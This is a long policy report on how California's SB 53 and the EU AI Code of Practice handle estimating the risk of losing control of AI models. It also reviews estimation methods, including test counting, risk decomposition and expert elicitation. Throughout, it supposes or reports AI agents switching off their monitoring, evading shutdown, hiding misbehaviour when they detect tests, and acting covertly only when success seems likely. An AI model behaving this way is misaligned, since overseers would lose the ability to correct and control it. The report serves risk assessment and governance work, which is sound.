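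SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding benchmark for these scores. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 frameworks would still have scored only 54%. SaferAI did not score model reports or internal practice, so a company that estimated likelihood there got no credit for it. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The low marks on risk tolerance are more reliable because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

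SB 53 should improve some of these documents. SaferAI gave xAI 0% on security measures because xAI said only that it had implemented appropriate ones. SB 53 requires covered developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a bare mention of those protections would raise the score only to 10%.

The duty to justify changes may have more effect. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's August 2025 framework replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind replaced a numerical example of dangerous acceleration in AI research with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its changes. SB 53 would now require a justification if the changes were material, but a developer can still drop a commitment if it explains why. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and published extensive reasons.

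The study is a baseline and cannot show what the law has achieved. When Stelling and colleagues updated their text in 2026, they kept the score for Anthropic's May 2025 policy because they considered that policy more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Although this is one judgement about one company, it suggests that a framework published for compliance can contain less than a voluntary one.

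### Whether outside standards could bring in an estimate

One of the ten framework topics might indirectly lead a developer to estimate the likelihood of harm. Developers must describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The EU Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, so a developer that fully incorporated the Code would have an estimation step in its California framework.

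The Code could reasonably count as a best practice, given how many of the largest developers have signed it. But Meta's refusal to sign makes "consensus" doubtful, and the Code is a way to comply with European law, not quite an international standard.

The answer may not matter much, because the statute again requires a developer only to describe its approach. A developer could do this by writing that it has reviewed the Code and follows it where appropriate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the duty when it says that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards. If the statute did require alignment, a developer whose framework lacked an estimation step might have to explain why.

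The Code is more likely to influence California through companies that find it convenient to use one framework for both jurisdictions. Any estimation step such a company adopts for the EU also becomes part of its California framework. The company must then follow that step in California and publish a summary of what it found, even though it might have given the EU the same estimate in confidence. A company can avoid this by keeping separate documents. This is workable, since Anthropic already has a compliance framework alongside its main safety policy.

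### Flexibility and its critics

The drafters deliberately left the content open. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required independent audits and a way to shut models down, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. The expert group he then convened recommended the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented SB 53 as a way to turn developers' voluntary commitments into law and put competitors on an equal footing in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

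Anthropic supported the bill for similar reasons. In its letter to the Assembly committee, it favoured disclosure over "prescriptive technical mandates" and warned that, without a law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a light law, but that does not affect whether its argument is sound. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the state laws from the think tank AEI, John Bailey also considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

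Another reason not to require a probability of losing control is that developers may not know how to estimate it well. SaferAI's results support this. Risk analysis had the lowest ceiling of the four areas it scored, with the best practices from all 12 companies combined reaching only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet, so a legislature that required a number in 2025 might have received a made-up one.

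Critics answer that flexibility leaves nothing to enforce except what companies choose to promise. ARI points out that the law itself would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it had identified in a model already in use. Moses similarly objects that developers write their own disclosures and that no law sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. In its report, as quoted by ARI, the expert group also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. Legislators removed mandatory audits, which would have started in 2030, before passing the bill.

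The drafters' argument supports leaving open the method for estimating likelihood, but it doesn't explain why the law doesn't require developers to address likelihood at all. The Legislature could have required each developer to state, in numbers or defined words, how likely it considers a catastrophic loss of control and why, or else to explain why it cannot say. That rule would not have tied developers to a method that might soon be outdated. Some would no doubt have answered with a stock paragraph about uncertainty. But the invented summary above would no longer have complied, and readers could have seen which companies had declined to answer.

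California may soon revisit these choices. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' report on implementing the law treats the level of detail in frameworks as a decision the state still has to make. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations under Newsom's September executive order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. The headline proposals do not include a duty to state the likelihood of losing control, though the new baseline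 standards could.

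## What the EU Code requires a developer to estimate and report

The Code requires every signatory to estimate the likelihood of losing control of a model, though a one-word estimate may be enough. SB 53 requires a developer to make this estimate only if it has committed to doing so in its own framework.

A signatory makes this estimate partway through a longer process, in which it identifies the systemic risks from a model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires this full process before a model goes on the market. The signatory must repeat the process if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions.

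### From a category of risk to a particular event

Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to look for systemic risks and assess those it finds, along with four that the Code specifies: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory then develops scenarios in which each risk might materialise. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be appropriate, but a useful loss-of-control scenario describes an event specific enough to estimate. For example, in a scenario invented here, an AI agent maintaining a cloud company's software switches off the monitoring that covers it, staff cannot shut it down for three days, and the outages cost European businesses €1 billion. A scenario in which "the model acts against its operators' wishes and causes serious harm"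 would be too vague for anyone to check later.

The signatory also needs evidence. Measure 3.1 covers background information from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. Measure 3.2 requires tests of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example through the tools and computing power it can use.

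For loss of control, a signatory would have only a weak argument for testing capabilities alone. The words "and/or" allow the argument, but the tests must suit the risk, and several of the Code's listed sources of loss of control are tendencies. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

Tests of a model's tendencies also have to meet the Code's standard of external validity, meaning their results must be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. If the cloud agent doesn't tamper with its monitoring in 1,000 test runs, the signatory still has to show that the runs were similar enough to the agent's real work, for instance by documenting how the two differ. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms, so a signatory has to consider whether the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test.

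Measure 3.3 requires a risk model, which sets out the pathway from the AI model to the harm. In the cloud scenario, harm occurs if the agent tries to switch off its monitoring and succeeds, staff fail to regain control quickly, and the outages spread. The signatory can look for evidence on each step. It must use methods that are at least state of the art, and it can draw on published work. In June 2026, Apollo Research published a threat map that traces pathways from the use of AI in AI research and development to loss of control.

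### A word, a matrix or a range

Measure 3.4 states that signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They may use numbers, words or both. The Code gives three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs a probability such as "unlikely" with a severity such as "high", and a matrix that pairs percentage ranges with amounts of damage in euros.

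The choice of format can hide large differences between estimates. Suppose two companies analyse the cloud scenario, each for its own agent and for the coming year. Both put the damage at about €1 billion, but Company A privately estimates the probability at 0.05% (one in 2,000) and Company B at 4% (one in 25). Both could reasonably call the scenario "unlikely". Here is how their estimates might look in each format.

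| Format | Company A (0.05%) | Company B (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Moderate | Moderate |
| Matrix in words | Probability: unlikely. Impact: high | Probability: unlikely. Impact: high |
| Matrix in numbers | 0.01–0.1%, €0.5–2 billion | 1–5%, €0.5–2 billion |

Multiplying the probability by the damage gives the expected loss, which is the average cost if the same situation arose many times. It is €0.5 million for Company A and €40 million for Company B, 80 times as much. A regulator could see this difference only in the numerical matrix. Company B has reason to spend far more on its monitoring, and the regulator has reason to ask whether Company B should release the agent at all.

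The single score conveys the least information. "Moderate" could describe a remote chance of disaster or a strong chance of something much smaller, so the reader cannot tell the probability or the severity. Such a score does not seem to fulfil a duty to estimate both. But because the Code offers it as an example, a signatory that uses one probably cannot be faulted for its choice of format.

Numbers can be uninformative too. If both companies used a band of 0–5%, their entries would again be identical. Measure 3.4 also doesn't require developers to state the period an estimate covers. A 4% chance could be for a whole year or for each month, and 4% each month comes to about 39% over a year if the months are independent.

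Words can work well if the signatory defines them. If Company B explained that "unlikely" means between 1% and 5% over the next twelve months, the AI Office would learn almost as much from its matrix in words as from the numerical one. Measure 3.4 does not require such definitions, but Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include "any information relevant to understanding" the results of the analysis. That surely includes the meaning of "unlikely", so the AI Office has a good argument for demanding a definition.

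The Code's recitals state that determining the best methods remains "an evolving challenge" and that scientific data may not yet permit a complete assessment of some risks. As in California, this is a reason not to insist on an exact percentage, but it does not justify leaving the words undefined.

The estimate must take into account what the signatory has learned from serious incidents. OpenAI, for example, presumably has to consider the Hugging Face break-in when it next estimates the risk of losing control of a similar model. The AI Office has also presented ways to use data on deployed models in assessing systemic risk, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account by the civil-society project CADE of a July meeting between the Office and signatories. Data on deployed models could show how often an agent interferes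 with its monitoring in real work, which a developer can otherwise only infer from tests.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. An honest estimate can therefore prevent a signatory from launching a product. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

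However, the decision does not have to depend on the estimate. For loss of control, a signatory must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add propensities or risk estimates to the definition. For example, a tier might begin when an agent can keep itself running on outside servers for a week without help. The Code lets signatories replace tiers with other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that every signatory must assess, which include loss of control. A company that wanted to judge loss of control solely by a limit on probability, such as one in 10,000 a year, would still have to define capability tiers.

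The estimate still has some influence, because the signatory must consider the results of its analysis when it decides and justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. If Company B's agent falls below the relevant tier but has an estimated 4% chance of causing €1 billion in damage, the company has to explain why the tier is still appropriate. If its file describes the risk only as "moderate", this conflict is much harder to see.

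Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. If the tier begins at a week of running independently, a cautious company might treat an agent that can run for four days as having reached it. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties to consider. A company can measure that accuracy only if its earlier assessments were more specific than "moderate", so that they could have turned out wrong.

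Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which gives a company a way around the acceptance decision by letting it consider advancing a model's capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. A company that relies on this clause is likely to ask how much danger it adds to what already exists, and might proceed even if it estimates that its own model's risk is high. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

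### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report has to contain far more than California's transparency report. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. Measure 7.3 requires the evidence behind the justification, including:

- the results of the risk modelling and the estimates of each systemic risk
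- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities and tendencies
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them
- the limitations of the safety measures

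The random samples matter for loss of control because they can show behaviour that a score doesn't reflect. The cloud agent might get a perfect score on a test even if it first looked for a way to disable the monitoring. Five samples could easily miss a rare attempt like this, but the signatory must also provide any record of the model's behaviour that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

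The invented California summary in which a model "did not reach our capability threshold" would fall well short of these requirements. A company could still send the AI Office hundreds of pages of evidence and give its risk estimate as "moderate". Officials could try to work out a probability themselves, but they wouldn't know what the company believed.

A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must include the justification required by Measure 7.2 but can omit the estimates required by Measure 7.3. The AI Office may therefore have a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable, but not its estimate of that risk, for up to three weeks after a release.

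### Conditions and forecasts

Measure 7.2 also requires signatories to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Any of these conditions occurring is a ground for updating the report. This gives the AI Office some way to check whether a verdict depends on the evidence.

For the cloud agent, a signatory might write that its justification fails if monitoring catches fewer than 95% of the violations that staff plant as tests, or if anyone finds a single unexplained attempt to disable the monitoring. The AI Office could later ask for the monitoring results and check them against these conditions. A signatory might instead write that its justification fails "if the model's capabilities materially increase". That would add nothing, because the Code already lists this as a reason to update a report, and any company could write the same sentence.

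Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to estimate in its framework, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a dated forecast of a specific event. If a company wrote in 2026 that it expected to cross its next loss-of-control tier between mid-2027 and mid-2028, the AI Office would eventually find out whether it was right.

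However, the forecast covers what a future model will be able to do, not whether people will lose control of it. A developer that trusts its safeguards could be certain of reaching the next tier within a year and still think a disaster extremely unlikely. A forecast of "one to five years" would also be hard to prove wrong in time to be useful. Even so, these forecasts could show whether a developer tends to underestimate its progress, and the AI Office could take that into account when reading the developer's other estimates.

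### Whether one company's number raises the standard

Measure 3.4 requires estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best. A method can therefore be state of the art before other companies accept it. If the standard depended on their acceptance, companies could keep it low by declining to improve.

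Suppose one signatory publishes a method that assigns a probability to each step of the cloud scenario, explains the evidence for each and checks past forecasts against what happened. Another signatory asks three managers to choose between "low", "moderate" and "high". Once the first method is public, the second company will struggle to describe its own as the forefront. It must also keep track of why it relies on a particular method, and the AI Office can ask to see that justification.

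This argument is limited because the state-of-the-art standard applies to the method, while Measure 3.4 separately allows results to be expressed in words. The second company could adopt the better method, calculate a probability of 4% and report "moderate". The AI Office could demand the 4% figure under Measure 7.3, just as it could demand a definition of "unlikely", but a signatory might not volunteer it.

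A company can also report a number without having a good method. If it simply guesses 0.1%, it has not advanced the state of the art, and its competitors have no reason to copy it. A numerical estimate in a Model Report may also be confidential and reach only the AI Office, which could not easily fault other companies for failing to match a method they have never seen. The recitals also accept a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the risk, so developers of weaker models may not have to use the most advanced one.

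One company's numerical estimate is therefore most likely to raise the standard if the company publishes its method and shows that the method works. Even then, other signatories would mainly change how they reach their estimates, and they could still express them in words unless the AI Office objected.

### Models that need less scrutiny

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

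To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences that could materially increase the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a company's most capable new model usually would not.

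The developer of a qualifying model does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report or give independent evaluators the usual access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The Code does not exempt the model from Measure 3.4, but signatories need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so the developer may be able to reuse the reference model's estimate. If the reference model predates the Code, there may be no estimate to reuse.

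The comparison works better for capabilities than for propensities. Two models can have the same benchmark scores while one is much more likely to evade monitoring. The developer must consider known differences in propensity, but it may not know about those it never tested for. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information, which gives the AI Office some basis for questioning a comparison based on little evidence.

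### What the public can read

When Measure 10.2 requires a public summary of a Model Report, the summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would make the safeguards less effective if published.

Companies A and B could both publish the sentence "We assessed the risk of loss of control as moderate and found it acceptable with our current safeguards." The sentence would be true of both agents and would probably count as a high-level description. Even if Company B had given the AI Office its 4% estimate and a full explanation, the public would see the same sentence from both companies. A company with a reassuring estimate could choose to publish it, and readers might then wonder about companies that did not publish theirs.

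### A framework that anyone can copy

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company's documents can adopt the Code's categories almost unchanged. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, so it does not record any real company's commitments. Between the August and November 2025 versions, METR added SB 53 as a source alongside the Code and wrote a new section on reports about internal use.

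Both versions list the Code's four specified risks as ones that are always selected for analysis, and both define loss of control in the Code's wording. They also follow the Code by basing risk tiers on capabilities and promising estimates of when models will reach higher tiers. For example, a model reaches the August version's tier for cyberattacks when it can solve challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. This threshold is specific enough to test, but it does not give the probability of an attack.

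METR released the document into the public domain, so any company can copy it. Copying the definitions does little harm, since every signatory has to assess the same four risks. METR left the more informative parts blank for each company to fill in from its own circumstances, such as the justification for the points at which it will run tests. METR warns in the November version that it does not believe the example is state of the art, so a signatory that only copied it would have trouble meeting the Code's standard for frameworks.

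Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. The report came out on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules.

### Guidance from the AI Office

The Commission has published guidance on several related subjects. In November 2025 it issued a template for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, analyses who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist.

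There seems to be no comparable guidance on Measure 3.4 and no template for Model Reports. The closest official work may be a paper in *Science* that the AI Office co-authored. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes the paper as covering how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. This is relevant to how much testing a company should do before making an estimate, but not to how it should express that estimate.

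The European Commission has also invited bids for outside help. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), includes tasks on loss of control. The contractor would hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It would also develop evaluations private to the Commission, along with a reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessments that use those evaluations. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, the whole tender, which also covers other risks, is worth €9.08 million.

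The template could give the AI Office a consistent way to record its own assessments of loss of control, but it would not automatically become the format for companies' Model Reports. It may also take time to develop. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the equivalent work on CBRN risks, including standardised reporting, over three years. There appears to have been no similar public announcement for loss of control.

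The AI Office has to compare reports that use different methods and scales. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that current requirements leave companies considerable discretion, and that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because they differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Companies have the same discretion when they evaluate loss-of-control risk.

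Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the Office also needs to see the judgements behind the technical results, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it decides to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For an estimate of loss of control, the relevant choices would include which scenarios and time period the company considered and the highest probability it would still call "unlikely".

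The AI Office could ask for much of this without rewriting the Code, because signatories must interpret the Code in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. It could publish a scale that defines the probability range each word covers and the time period each estimate covers, and companies could still answer in words. The chairs who led the drafting expected the Code to need this kind of support. In their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy, they called for continuing guidance on compliance and regular reviews, perhaps every two years.

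## How the likelihood of losing control of a model can be estimated

It is not clear which methods for estimating loss-of-control risk meet the Code's state-of-the-art standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew partly on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what counts as state of the art. A California developer that volunteered an estimate would face the same difficulty.

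### Counting clean tests

The simplest method is to test a model many times and count how often it misbehaves. If it never does, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure.

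The rule is less reassuring for AI models because people use them so often. After 10,000 tests without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 events over 100 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected event over those uses, the developer would need 300 million such tests, three times the number of uses.

The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess, so the true number of events could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, in drug safety, the same rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. A developer that reported "up to 30,000 events" as its estimate would be mistaking the upper limit for a best guess.

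Tests that find no harm are much better evidence about common behaviour than about rare behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far 520 prompts with no harmful result should change someone's mind. That record cuts the odds that a model causes harm once in 100 prompts, rather than once in 200, by about 93%. It cuts the odds that the rate is one in 1,000, rather than one in 2,000, by only 23%. Attempts to escape control would probably be much rarer still.

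Better tests can help more than additional ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a test exposes a dangerous model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. One clean result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. But a developer would need to know those two percentages, and measuring them for loss of control would require dangerous models to try the test on.

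Developers can also use near misses to estimate the risk of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad response if someone tried it repeatedly, then used the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, it used at most 1,000 prompts to make predictions about sets of up to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This method is far better than just counting failures, but it works only if the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

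Loss of control would probably take several steps, which makes clean tests even harder to interpret, because the risk also depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails a step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent had failed ten tests at each step. If every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, but only 10 if it kept its progress.

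These calculations require the developer to report how many tests it ran and what it counted as one test. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a reported rate of 0% does not establish that no events occurred, because the developer may have rounded down. In the company reports the paper examined, one figure from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times, so neither number can be used directly as n in the formula.

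### When the model recognises a test

The 3/n bound fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose it detected 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and behaved well in them for that reason. Only the other 1,000 would be evidence of how it behaves in real work. The bound would then rise to 0.3%, or 300,000 events in 100 million uses, assuming the model never misclassified real work as a test.

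The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison does not prove that the suspicion made it safer. In one case, a model noted that it was probably in a test where refusing might be the right answer, then went ahead anyway.

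Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are stronger evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment on models with downloadable weights in which similar changes had little or no effect.

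Tests can also overstate the risk. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave worse in a test because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, and has to find out how its own model reacts.

### Breaking the event into steps

A developer can also divide a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each. The table shows an example for one model over a year of use inside the company. The percentages are illustrative.

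| Step | Low | High | Evidence that would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a harmful propensity | 1% | 20% | Tests that offer apparent chances to misbehave; study of the model's internal workings |
| If so, it makes a serious attempt | 10% | 50% | Logs of real use, including minor unauthorised actions |
| Nobody stops the attempt in time | 5% | 30% | The share of planted attempts that monitoring catches; timed shutdown drills |
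| The result is catastrophic | 1% | 10% | Studies of the systems the model can reach; records of past outages and cyberattacks |

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.00005%, or one in two million. Multiplying the high ones gives 0.3%, or about one in 330. The high estimate is 6,000 times the low one, even though no single row seems unreasonably vague.

The first row contributes most to the spread, because its high figure is 20 times its low one. If better tests narrowed that range to between 5% and 10%, the overall spread would fall from a factor of 6,000 to a factor of 600. This is one reason to spend more on studying a model's tendencies, even though capabilities are easier to measure.

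The full range is also somewhat misleading, because all four figures are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If a simulation drew each figure at random from its range, treating every doubling as equally likely, the middle 90% of its results would span a factor of only about 70. Reporting only the product of the high figures would be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious upper bounds compounds their pessimism.

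The narrower range is valid only if the four figures are independent, meaning that a high value in one row does not make a high value in another more likely. They may well not be, since a more capable AI model might be both more likely to make an attempt and harder to stop. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models rely on the assumption of independence, and that it is rarely justified. Adding parameters to a risk model makes the assumption harder to check, because five parameters form ten pairs that could be related and ten parameters form 45.

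The steps can also depend on each other. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the steps all succeed whenever some hidden condition holds. If two steps each succeed 10% of the time, the chance that both succeed would be 1% if they were independent. But if both succeed whenever the hidden condition holds, and it holds 10% of the time, the chance is 10%.

Something similar could happen with monitoring if a developer measured how often it catches attempts planted by staff, then applied that rate to a model that acts only when it predicts it will succeed. If the true chance of failing to stop the model were 90% instead of 30%, the top of the overall range would triple to 0.9%. The developer should estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, which is harder than measuring each on its own.

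### Means, motive and opportunity

In April 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide to the evidence that developers should collect. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, wrote it for companies that report on internal use under the rules in California, New York and the EU. It covers both models that misbehave on their own initiative and employees who misuse them. For misbehaving models, it sorts the evidence under three headings:

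- **Means** is whether the model could cause the harm, including without anyone noticing. The evidence includes tests of its skill at software engineering, AI research and cyberattacks, and of how much of its reasoning people can read.
- **Motive** is whether the model is inclined to cause harm. Developers can look at how it behaves when it appears to be unobserved, whether it cheats on tasks, and what it has done in real use.
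- **Opportunity** is whether its circumstances would let it. This depends on the model's permissions, how often monitoring catches known bad behaviour, and whether the safeguards hold when testers set a model against them.

This evidence would help with the first three rows of the table. Motive covers propensity and attempts, while means and opportunity together help determine whether anyone stops the model. The guide is less useful for the last row, because the scale of a disaster depends largely on hospitals, power grids and other systems outside the company.

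Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on means to weaken soonest. Arguments based on opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its own safeguards by attacking them. They think motive will probably matter most in the long run, because a capable model with broad access may have both the means and the opportunity.

Under the reporting standards in section 3.3 of the guide, developers should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, explain any evidence they leave out, and acknowledge uncertainty and set bounds on it "where possible". The standards do not call for probabilities. Delaney and colleagues reason that false precision is worse than acknowledged uncertainty. A developer could meet the standard on bounds with a range such as "between 5% and 30%", but it could also follow the guide closely and conclude only that the risk is low.

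The guide also lets developers argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This comparison may be easier to make than an absolute estimate, but it doesn't show how large the total risk is. If public models become more dangerous each year, a company's internal model could keep passing the comparison while the chance of disaster rises.

### Looking for unsafe interactions

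The four-step calculation assumes that a disaster begins with a model trying to do harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing it. The model may never try to do harm in the passive case, so the calculation would miss this kind of loss of control.

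Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have methods for finding problems of this kind. In one, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives. For every action a controller can take, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, not take it, or take it too late. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and what would prevent it.

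For example, suppose the monitoring on a coding agent works as designed and the staff who read its alerts do their jobs correctly. If the agent changes the code every few seconds and the alerts take half an hour to arrive, the staff may still be unable to stop it in time. No component has failed, so a calculation based on component failure rates would show no problem.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. In those documents, they found someone who could temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. They also found no one named to carry out the catastrophic risk assessments and quarterly summaries that California requires. Companies may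 have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders cannot check.

Such an analysis lists dangers and missing safeguards without estimating likelihoods. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same material. Still, the method could improve a numerical estimate. A developer that discovered the half-hour delay would know that it had overestimated its chance of stopping an attempt in time.

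### Expert judgement and quantitative models

When tests and records cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of losing control of a model, a developer can ask experts. In a structured exercise, each expert first gives an estimate and the reasons for it. The group then discusses its disagreements, the experts revise their estimates, and the organisers combine them. The discussion lets the experts correct misunderstandings without having to agree on one answer.

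*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk-estimation method developed at SaferAI. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into parameters: the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how a model with particular test scores would change each parameter. The experts give a most likely value and a range. A simulation combines their estimates to calculate results such as the probability that annual damage will exceed a stated sum.

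Murray and colleagues intend the method to work for loss of control, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. They also warn that the method probably understates the total risk when rare, extreme events account for much of it, as they presumably do for loss of control.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of this approach fails for loss of control. Analysts of cyberattacks have decades of records and a standard catalogue of the steps that attackers take. Loss of control has no such catalogue, no catastrophe has yet occurred, and tests of propensity are too immature to supply reliable figures. Jakub Kryś, a co-author of the paper, works at SaferAI, so the disagreement is not simply between rival organisations.

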